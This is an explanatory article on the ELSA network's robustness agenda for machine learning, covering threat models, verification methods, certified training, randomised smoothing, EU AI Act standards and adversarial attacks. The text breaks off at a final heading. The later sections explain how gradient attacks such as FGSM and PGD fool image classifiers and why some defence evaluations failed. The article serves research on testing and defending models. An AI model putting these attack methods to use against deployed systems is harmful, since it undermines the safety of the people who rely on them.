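# Technical robustness and safety of machine learning: the ELSA grand challenge

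## What the ELSA agenda asks for

A machine-learning model learns a task from examples, such as labelled photographs, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its technical robustness is its ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs differ from those examples. Some differences have natural causes, as when a vision model trained on sunny streets is used in snow. Attackers create others deliberately, for example by changing an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the model misidentify the object. Failures of either kind matter most where mistakes have serious consequences, as in driving, medicine or computer security.

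In August 2023, ELSA, a European research network, published a research agenda built around three "grand challenges". The first, technical robustness and safety, is to develop models that withstand such changes, with mathematical guarantees wherever possible.

### The network and its agenda

ELSA stands for European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI. The European Union funded it from 1 September 2022. It had 26 founding members, and its coordinator was Mario Fritz of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. Funding was due to end in August 2025, but Engel (2025), in *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026*, reported that the European Commission had extended it by twelve months. Fifteen more institutions joined after the extension, according to the ELLIS Society's *ELSA Expands*.

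ELSA published version 1.0 of its agenda, *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI*, on 31 August 2023. The robustness chapter is based on a separate project report, for which ELSA (2023) names Ambra Demontis, Angelo Sotgiu, Maura Pintor and Battista Biggio as lead authors.

The chapter's title is broader than the name in the original plan. The funding proposal, as recorded in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, called the first challenge "Robustness guarantees and certification". Success under that name would require proofs, but the broader title also covers better tests and models that flag their uncertain predictions.

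ELSA planned to update the agenda but appears to have published only version 1.0. ELSA slides posted in April 2026 still list the agenda as "to be updated 2025". No final project report seems to have appeared either. The latest public report, CORDIS's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, covers work up to February 2024. It describes progress on robustness as "in line with the plan" but gives no measurements, so evidence of how far anyone has met the challenge has to come from the research literature.

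### How to measure robustness

Whether a model is robust depends on what it has to withstand. A threat model is an explicit statement of what an attacker knows, can change and wants. For image classifiers, a common threat model lets the attacker inspect the whole network and change each pixel value by at most a fixed amount ε, often 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. All the altered versions of an image x that these rules allow form its perturbation set:

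B(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i }

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within set limits, so that the model gets it wrong. One such limit caps the largest change to any single value in the input, which is a bound on the L∞ norm of the change. The L∞ norm is one of the Lp norms, a family of size measures that also includes ordinary straight-line distance (L2).

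Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs x for which a model f predicts the correct label y for every x′ in the perturbation set B(x). Testing every x′ is infeasible. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each with up to 17 permitted settings when ε is 8, so the number of combinations can have about 3,780 digits.

Researchers therefore estimate upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy. An attack searches B(x) for an adversarial example. If it finds one, the model is not robust on that image. If it fails, a better search might still succeed, so the share of images that survive an attack is an upper bound. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no member of B(x) changes the answer. A completed proof shows that the model is robust on that image, but verifiers can also fail on robust images because they use approximations and run out of time. The share of test inputs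 with a completed proof, called the certified accuracy, is thus a lower bound.

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly. The other 10 count as failures because B(x) includes the unaltered image. An attack causes errors on 30 of the 90, and a verifier proves that 40 of the remaining 60 are robust. Robust accuracy then lies between 40% and 60%, with 20 images undecided. A stronger attack can only lower the upper bound, and a stronger verifier can only raise the lower bound. The attack and verifier must use the same perturbation set, because a proof for ε = 2 and an attack at ε = 8 bound different quantities.

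The example also shows how a weak test makes a model look more robust than it is. If the attack had succeeded on only 10 images, the same model would have scored 80%. Researchers therefore put most trust in adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence using knowledge of how it works.

Researchers use other terms for natural changes. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and an out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training data did not represent. Usually nobody can write down a perturbation set for "another city" or "next year's software", so researchers cannot calculate upper and lower bounds on robustness and instead measure accuracy on whatever new data they can collect. They also measure calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. For example, when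 a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct.

### The diagnosis and the case for guarantees

The ELSA agenda starts from two problems with measuring robustness. Formal methods do not scale to realistic models and applications, while empirical tests tend to overestimate robustness and offer no assurance that the analysis is reliable. In the example, the verifier's 40% falls towards zero as networks grow, while the attack's 60% remains too high, so the interval between them becomes too wide to be useful. Some attacks also fail silently. Many attacks follow the model's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the error fastest. When that optimisation gets stuck, the model looks robust although the attack has not really tested it. ELSA's researchers built debugging tools to catch such cases.

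ELSA insists on proofs, though they are hard to get, because a model with a small average error can still fail in the worst case. Ordinary training reduces the average error, but an attacker will look for the one input on which the model fails. If a defence works only against known attacks, attackers will develop new ones. ELSA calls this arms race "neither satisfying nor sustainable" because a later attack can break any promise made today. A proof covers every attack that the threat model allows, including those that nobody has invented yet. ELSA aims to "eliminate whole types of attacks and vulnerabilities for good", and gives randomised smoothing as an example of a method that already does this. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority answer, which yields a statistical guarantee.

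ELSA qualifies this argument by noting that every guarantee depends on a formal model of the adversary, which may be unrealistic. A proof that small changes to every pixel cannot fool a sign detector does not cover a sticker, which changes a few pixels a lot. So a proof ends the race only for attacks within its threat model, and attackers are free to use others. ELSA therefore keeps research on attacks in its programme to find out which threats are real. Modelling the adversary is hardest where the limits of an attack are difficult to specify at all, as with language models, which the agenda covers in a separate case study.

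ELSA also expects that developers will often be unable to get both the guarantee they want and the performance they need. It recommends extensive, systematic testing as the next best option, but warns that no amount of testing can cover every traffic situation a self-driving car might meet. It also recommends ordinary safety engineering: redundant sensors, monitoring, and fast recovery after an attack. This is sensible, but a system can satisfy much of the agenda without any proof about the model inside it.

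### Four research challenges

The first challenge is security testing and robustness evaluation. ELSA proposes a "what-if" analysis, in which engineers list in advance the attacks and unusual conditions that a system may face, then measure the model under each. Natural out-of-distribution inputs are slow to collect, and it is often unclear whether an input is out-of-distribution. Artificial changes are easier to produce, but verification works only if the changes can be described mathematically and the system is simple enough. Otherwise, testers search for inputs that make the model fail, much as software engineers feed a program many odd inputs to make it crash. ELSA also objects that evaluators usually test a model by itself, although in use it is one component of a larger system.

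Robust and certifiable learning, the second challenge, is the most mathematical part of the agenda. ELSA identifies five gaps in what certification could do in 2023:

- Most proofs cover only norm-bounded changes. Turning a photograph by five degrees alters many pixels by far more than ε, though a person sees the same scene, so a proof about B(x) does not reach it. ELSA wants measures of similarity that fit the application, such as how far an object has moved or how the light has changed, and proofs that use them.
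- Existing definitions assume labels. Robust accuracy needs a correct answer for every test input, and labelling large datasets is expensive. For models that learn from unlabelled data, ELSA suggests defining robustness by the quality of the model's internal representation of its inputs.
- Certificates for single inputs do not cover distribution shift, in which the whole population of inputs changes. ELSA sees the first obstacle as theoretical: someone has to turn a practical requirement, such as working in another city, into a precise specification before anyone can prove it. It expects causal reasoning to help.
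- Certification often does not scale to complex networks. Larger inputs and deeper networks both add to the difficulty. Scale also limits certified training, in which developers train a model so that its robustness becomes easier to prove.
- Speed competes with precision. An exact method settles every case if it has enough time. An approximate method calculates bounds on what the network can output, which is faster but leaves some robust inputs unproved; dividing the problem into smaller pieces and bounding each piece can recover the exact answer. Statistical methods are fast, and ELSA considers them sufficient for many applications, but their estimates may be unsound, which means that they can pass an input that is not robust.

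Models will meet inputs they cannot handle, and the third challenge, uncertainty estimation, is to make them signal when this happens. ELSA highlights two approaches. Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, say 90% of the time. Bayesian methods compare predictions from many plausible settings of the network's parameters and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. ELSA argues that the benefit often does not justify the extra computation. Conformal prediction's standard guarantee also assumes that new inputs resemble the data used to set it up, and a distribution shift breaks that assumption.

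The last challenge is to understand how robustness, privacy, explainability and fairness affect one another. Researchers had studied this much less than how each property affects accuracy. ELSA cites *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu et al., 2021), which found that adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacked versions of its training data, can widen the differences in accuracy between classes of images. ELSA wants theorems that bound how much of one property a developer must give up for another, and that show when a model can have both.

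### Two use cases

ELSA attached two practical problems to the challenge. One is driving, where vision models label every pixel of a street scene or draw boxes around the objects in it. The benchmark compares how well models trained on identical data withstand natural disturbances such as sun glare or a dirty sensor, work in an unfamiliar city or with another camera, detect objects of unknown categories, and characterise their own uncertainty.

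The other case is malware detection on Android phones. Detectors that learn from examples lose accuracy quickly as software evolves, and small manipulations of a malicious app can get it past them. Here the perturbation set consists of changes to the app rather than to pixels. For instance, an attacker may add up to a fixed number of calls to system functions, provided the malware still works. Two of the benchmark's three tracks test detectors on manipulated apps and the third tests them on newer ones, so ELSA can find out whether a defence against deliberate changes also slows the loss of accuracy over time.

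ELSA emphasizes guarantees, but its own two benchmarks reward models that do well in tests. The agenda's metrics for them include detection rates, false alarms and performance over successive periods, but not certified accuracy.

### What European law requires

ELSA wrote its agenda while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and observed that nobody yet knew how to carry out the robustness assessments the law would require. The Act became law in 2024. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or as safety components of medical devices, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout the system's life. For robustness, systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and the article lists backups and fail-safe plans as one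 way to achieve this. For cybersecurity, systems must be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their behaviour, with measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data where appropriate. The article doesn't set an ε or a minimum robust accuracy, or require proofs.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act places what machine-learning researchers call adversarial robustness under cybersecurity. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to connect the Act's legal terms with machine-learning research, partly to inform the technical standards that are supposed to spell out the Act's requirements.

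Those standards are late, which has delayed the law's application. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites their delay as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the duties for high-risk systems in listed areas of use now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

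No harmonised European standard for robustness exists yet. A harmonised standard is one that the EU has published in its Official Journal, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to cover robustness, among other topics. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 the only harmonised standard under the AI Act concerned quality management. Work on the robustness text has barely begun. In May 2025 the plan was to cover accuracy and robustness together in Part 2 of a series that DIN, the German standards body, lists as *AI trustworthiness framework*. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) shows that by July 2026 Part 2 had become a standard on transparency. DIN lists a new project for robustness alone, Part 5, with a start date of 4 August 2026.

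The companion standard on cybersecurity, which covers adversarial examples, is further along. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a draft went out for comment in May 2026 and publication is planned for January 2027. In the meantime, providers can use a non-binding guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, or the international ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. According to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, one part of that series explains how to select and apply formal methods to prove robustness properties. Following the guide or the series does not give providers the presumption of compliance.

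Even when the planned European standards are finished, providers who follow them may still have to make the hardest choice themselves, which is what to put in the threat model. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness depends on which aspects of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand, and where it operates. The standards aim to cover all sectors at once and do not offer that level of detail.

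## Proofs that a network is robust

Once a developer has chosen a perturbation set B(x), whether a network is robust on a given image x is a mathematical question. A neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs, passes each sum through a simple function and repeats this layer by layer until it has one score per class. The most common function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The network is robust on x if the margin is above zero for every image in B(x).

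### Exact verification and why it is hard

Without ReLUs, the lowest margin would be easy to find, because the network would be a single linear function. Each ReLU splits the problem into two cases, since it outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise leaves the input unchanged. The network is linear within any combination of cases, but n ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ combinations.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. They built networks that encode logical formulas, so that finding an adversarial example amounts to solving the formula. Checking a proposed adversarial example is quick, but every known method of finding one or ruling it out can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size. Their solver lets ReLUs temporarily take impossible values, repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its active and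 inactive cases only if it has to repair it repeatedly.

They tried it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on turns to prevent collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allows up to about 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

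### Bounds and branching

A cheaper approach is to calculate a range that certainly contains the margin. If the bottom of the range is above zero, the network is robust. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1, and this margin:

margin = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.3

Interval bounds track only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between 0.8 and 1.2, so the margin lies between 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.1 and 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.7. Because the lower end is negative, these bounds don't prove that the network is robust, although it is. Both expressions are always positive, so the ReLUs change nothing, x₁ cancels, and the margin is 2x₂ + 0.3, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The interval calculation gives a wider range because it combines a low x₁ in one term with a high x₁ in the other, and no single input has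 both.

Linear relaxation avoids that mistake by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the inputs, so terms can cancel. In this example it finds the exact range. It loses precision when a ReLU's input z can be either negative or positive, because the ReLU is not linear over that range. If z runs from l to u, the verifier encloses the ReLU between a line αz below, with α between 0 and 1, and the line u(z − l)/(u − l) above. With z between −1 and 1, the upper line allows an output of 0.5 at z = 0, where the true output is 0, and such gaps add up over many layers.

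Branch-and-bound recovers the lost precision. When a bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem in two and bounds each part. It can split an input range, or it can treat z < 0 and z ≥ 0 separately, which makes that ReLU exactly linear in each case. In the example, cutting the range of x₁ into four pieces of width 0.05 raises the interval lower bound to 0.05 on every piece, so four trivial calculations complete the proof. The verifier drops each part it has proved and keeps splitting the rest. With enough time it finds a proof or a counterexample, so it is as complete as an exact method. Its worst-case running time is still exponential, but it usually finishes much sooner. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of about two minutes per question, though faster hardware accounts for some of the gain.

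### Training networks that are easier to prove

Verifiers cannot prove robustness for most networks that were not trained for verification, even when the networks seem robust. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, used adversarial training on a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. The network withstood a strong set of attacks on 42% of test images when the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The verifier could not complete a proof for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

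Certified training makes the bounds part of the training objective. In interval bound propagation (IBP), the developer calculates interval bounds on the scores for each training image and penalises the network for the worst margin those bounds allow. This favours weights that give tight intervals, but it limits what the network can learn. Surprisingly, training with tighter relaxations produces worse networks than training with the looser intervals. One possible explanation is that tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise.

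In *Certified Training*, Mark Müller and colleagues (2023) reduced the loss of accuracy with a method called SABR. It searches for an adversarial example and calculates intervals only for a small box around it. This no longer gives a valid bound on the worst case, but training doesn't need one because a full verifier checks the finished network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR reached 63.6% certified accuracy and 77.9% ordinary accuracy, compared with 56.0% and 67.5% for IBP.

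Those figures come from *CTBench*, in which Yuhao Mao and colleagues (2024) retrained the main methods with equal care. Much of the advantage claimed for newer methods disappeared once the older ones had well-chosen settings. At 8/255, IBP and SABR score almost the same, both at 35.3%.

Melis and colleagues went a little further by having a network learn from the adversarially trained one described above. Its certified accuracy at 8/255 is 35.8%, and it withstands attacks on 36.7% of images, so its robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. However, ordinary accuracy fell from 73.6% to 53.7%.

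In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), Matthew Mirman, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev proved that for any network classifying just three points, there is a valid robustness requirement that interval analysis cannot prove. The theorem doesn't apply to branch-and-bound, which is one reason to train with intervals but verify with a stronger method.

Designers can also build a network so that proving its robustness takes little computation. A function's Lipschitz constant K limits how fast its output can change. Moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most K × d, so if an image has margin m, no change shorter than m/K can flip the answer. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K for the network, but it is usually far too large to be useful. Designers therefore use layers that preserve distances, for which the product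 is tight. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such a network to two billion parameters (adjustable weights), when most earlier ones had at most 32 million.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies, needs no access to the network's inner workings, so it can certify models too large for a verifier. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter (2019) proved its standard guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability of the winning answer and pB an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. The answer cannot change for any alteration with Euclidean length below

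R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The reason is that a small alteration only shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, a shift of length d lowers the winner's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and raises the runner-up's by the corresponding amount. R is the distance at which the two would meet.

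With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of this size can turn one value from black to white. But a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing all of them by δ is a change of Euclidean length δ × √150,528, or about 388δ. The certificate therefore covers a change of only about 0.003 in every value at once, which is less than one of 255 brightness steps.

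Other kinds of noise do not solve this. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Aounon Kumar and colleagues, 2020) showed that for a wide class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable change per pixel shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the input. Going from a CIFAR-10 image to a 224 by 224 one multiplies d by 49, which divides the limit by seven. Smoothing does eliminate a type of attack, as ELSA argued, but when an attack can alter every pixel of a large photograph, smoothing rules out only very small changes.

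The guarantee is also statistical and applies only to the smoothed classifier. Cohen and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error for each certificate. With that many copies, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even if the classifier gives every copy the same answer. Adding more noise (a larger σ) raises this limit but makes the image harder to classify.

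### Verification in 2026

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, best shows what general-purpose tools can do. Its main track in 2026 had 3,373 timed questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

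The 94% is not a certified accuracy. Participants propose the questions and vote on which to include, and many concern tiny networks. Nearly a third of the questions come from one benchmark about sentences. In that benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the classifier that takes the list as input, which has about 4,000 parameters. Other networks are much larger. α,β-CROWN gave proofs for all 18 questions about VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

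Verifiers sometimes make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools. The counts ranged from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate, whose developer blamed a last-minute bug, and NeuralSAT had 94. The organisers want tools to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check.

The table gives the highest certified accuracies in these 2026 sources for methods without random sampling. The limits are measured in the L∞ or L2 (Euclidean) norm. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

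| Images | Permitted change | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | 66.0% | 83.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 40.4% | 54.8% | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | L∞, 1/255 | 28.4% | 41.9% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 81.7% | 92.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | 41.2% | 57.0% | Hu and colleagues |
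| ImageNet | L2, 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% | Hu and colleagues |

SortNet, an older Lipschitz network, achieved the 40.4%, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still calls Lipschitz methods the undisputed leaders in that setting. The L2 rows look better partly because the permitted changes are smaller. A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, shifts each pixel value by less than a tenth of one brightness step.

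Smoothing does much better on ImageNet. In 2022, *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the added noise from each copy before classifying it. This certified 71% of test images for L2 changes up to 0.5. Methods of this kind still lead on ImageNet, according to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), but they are slow.

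### Transformers and language models

Most current AI systems are transformers, which combine information from different parts of the input by multiplying quantities that depend on that input. These products are harder to bound than ReLUs. The networks in VNN-COMP's vision transformer benchmark have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved them robust to changes of up to 1/255 on 123 of 200 images. Another tool, ACT, which gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, reported proofs for all 200. But the benchmark's designers had removed images with known adversarial examples, so a program that always answered "robust" would also have scored 100%.

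Researchers have started to bound how far small changes can spread through language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) encloses each layer's possible outputs in a zonotope, a shape defined by a centre and bounded steps in a set of directions. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, keeps the same next word when its numerical input shifts by up to 0.002. It certified 54% of 50 samples, but some certificates were false because the method sometimes underestimated its errors. Raising the safety factor from 1.5 to 2 removed every known false certificate and reduced the share certified to 40%. This is useful evidence but not a proof, since further tests could still expose errors. Keeping the same next word under tiny numerical shifts also does not show that a model will resist a reworded request. Guarantees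 for language models in use therefore have to come from the system around the model, and are better discussed with the attacks they are meant to stop.

### Which of the agenda's gaps have narrowed

The size of networks that can be certified has grown most where designers build networks for certification or use smoothing. Size remains a problem for general verifiers, even with certified training. Ladner and colleagues report results for two CIFAR-10 networks, one wider than the other, trained to withstand input changes of up to 2/255. The wider network had higher ordinary accuracy (85.4% against 83.5%) but lower certified accuracy (60.3% against 66.0%). The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images, so the results don't show which network is more robust, and it may well be the wider one.

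Progress beyond bounded norms has been uneven. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether an object classifier withstands every camera movement in a given range, which is close to what ELSA asked for. The best tools proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples for six, but the movements are only around a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Statistical methods covered far larger movements before the agenda was written. *TSS* (Linyi Li and colleagues, 2021) certified 30.4% of ImageNet test images against rotations of up to 30 degrees.

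Object detection, part of ELSA's driving case, also has a benchmark. α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 66 of 72 cases for a much-reduced detector that works on images 52 pixels wide. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 traffic-sign cases, mainly because the networks are fragile. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of those cases.

ELSA researchers have extended certification to explanations. Many tools explain a classifier's answer by highlighting the pixels that influenced it, but an invisible change to the image can alter the highlights without changing the answer. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Alaa Anani and colleagues, including ELSA's coordinator Mario Fritz, label each pixel as important or unimportant, repeat this on noisy copies of the image, and certify the labels that cannot change under a small L2 perturbation. The method worked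 with 12 explanation techniques on five ImageNet models. It connects robustness and explainability, whose relationship the agenda called poorly understood, though a stable explanation can still be wrong.

### Whether the proved property matters

Critics object that certification proves robustness to the wrong attacks. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) argued that real attackers seldom need to keep their changes invisible. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over.

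A robustness proof can guarantee that a network gives a wrong answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Florian Tramèr and colleagues (2020) altered images within a certified perturbation set until people assigned them to a different class. The model provably kept its original answer, which was now wrong. When a deployed network classifies a new image whose correct label is unknown, a certificate shows only that the answer is stable.

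Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the verified network also differs from the program that runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) concludes that existing techniques for verifying networks cannot rule out faults in the software itself. VNN-COMP had to change its rules in 2026 because rounding could make two contradictory answers both count as correct.

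Robustness proofs are most convincing for control systems, where the inputs are physical quantities and engineers can state what they need. One ACAS Xu requirement is that if another aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" must stay within a set limit. The perturbation set is a range of real situations, and the proof covers all of them. Other VNN-COMP benchmarks test whether a controller keeps a drone stable or whether a safety rule holds in every state a machine can reach. On the drone benchmark, the two best tools settled all 80 cases and proved stability in 68. These proofs still depend on an accurate model of the machine, and in the drone benchmark that model is a neural network trained to approximate the physics.

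The objection is weak for small controllers but strong for image classifiers. Unfortunately, the networks with the most meaningful requirements are also among the smallest. The drone network has 275 parameters, and each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. For vision, a norm-bounded proof should be treated as a minimum requirement. A classifier that changes its answer when pixel values change by 1/255 is unlikely to cope with glare or a dirty lens, but one that is proven robust to such changes may still fail on both.

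## Experiments with deliberate attacks

Verifiers cannot handle most networks in use, so most evidence about robustness comes from attacking models and counting errors. Each test gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and for years many published bounds were far too high.

### Why small changes add up

A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results. If it has 1,000 weights of 0.1 and an attacker raises every input by 0.01, the score rises by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1, which may be enough to change the answer. The attacker lowers any input whose weight is negative. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the total shift is εmn, where n is the number of inputs, m is the average magnitude of the weights and ε is the largest permitted change to each input. The shift therefore grows with the number of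 inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. In the example, raising or lowering each input by 0.01 at random typically moves the score by only about 0.03. A model can therefore work well with a noisy camera and still fail under attack.

For a neural network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses the gradient to find whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then moves every value by ε in that direction. They concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions of the network. The network was also less linear in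 the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Linearity explains why many small changes can have a large effect, but it does not fully describe deep networks.

### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote attack and defence as a single minimax problem:

minimise over θ: the average over training examples (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(θ, x′, y) over x′ in B(x) ]

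Here θ is the network's weights and L is its error, or loss. The inner part is the attack, which searches the perturbation set for the most damaging image. The outer part is training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that image.

The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. After each step, it moves any pixel value that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. Adversarial training runs this attack on each batch of training images and updates the weights using the attacked images.

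If the inner maximum were computed exactly, a small loss on an image would guarantee that no permitted change to that image could fool the network. PGD finds a high loss, but not necessarily the highest. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were all similar, which led them to conjecture that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of test images correctly under attack.

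Training on random noise is no substitute for adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network for recognizing handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples after ordinary training, between 86% and 90% after training with noise, and 17.9% after adversarial training.

### Attacks that fail silently

Many other defences appeared to work much better than adversarial training until researchers tested them with proper attacks. Some made the gradient useless to attackers without removing the adversarial examples. In other cases, the evaluators had stopped the attack too soon or run it on a simplified copy of the model. Researchers published guidelines to prevent such mistakes, but later work found 13 more defences that were less robust than their developers had thought.

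*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021), a study partly funded by ELSA, turned the guidelines into automatic checks. It describes six ways an attack can fail and gives a warning sign for each. One check is for attacks that find an adversarial example and then discard it. The versions of PGD in four widely used software libraries had this bug and returned the last image tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the model.

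Another check is to run the attack with no limit on ε. The attacker can then turn the image into anything, including a picture of another class, so an adversarial example must exist. If the attack still can't find one, it is faulty.

Pintor and colleagues re-tested seven defences already known to have been evaluated badly or to be hard to evaluate, using 100 images for each. The checks identified problems in every original test, and repairing the attacks gave very different results:

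| Defence | Main problem with the original attack | Accuracy under original attack | Accuracy under repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients could not be calculated reliably | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Gradients were mostly noise | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Gradients changed at every prediction | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | The attack ran for only ten steps | 48% | 0% |
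| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | The attack stopped early and its steps were too small | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | The attack ignored the compression step | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | The attack stopped early or got stuck in the "reject" class | 75% | 3% |

An adversarially trained network triggered none of the warnings, and its robust accuracy stayed at 48%. This is reassuring, but an attack that passes all six checks may still be weaker than one nobody has tried. Pintor and colleagues also tested six more recent defences with two standard attacks, and called those evaluations unreliable because the attacks failed on some images even with no limit on ε. They checked only ten images per model, though, and the check does not measure how far the true robust accuracy lies below the reported figure.

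An attack's strength also depends on the software that implements it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), also partly funded by ELSA, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers. Each attack could run the model forwards or backwards at most 2,000 times per image. To score an attack, the study plotted the model's accuracy against the size of the permitted change and measured the area under the curve. A strong attack makes accuracy fall quickly, leaving a small area. The study then compared this area with that of an ideal attack, which combined the best result from any implementation on each image. A score of 100% means the attack always matched the ideal.

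One attack, APGD, scored 90.9% in its developers' version and 26% in a popular library, for the same models and the same kind of change. The library restarted the attack five times by default, which used up the budget before the attack could look for smaller changes. On ImageNet, the developers' version scored only 39.1% for L∞ changes, while another library's version, which optimised a different measure of error, scored 97%. A company that tests its model with the wrong default setting could report much higher robustness than the model has. No single attack reached 100%, which is a good reason to run several.

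### The common test and the records

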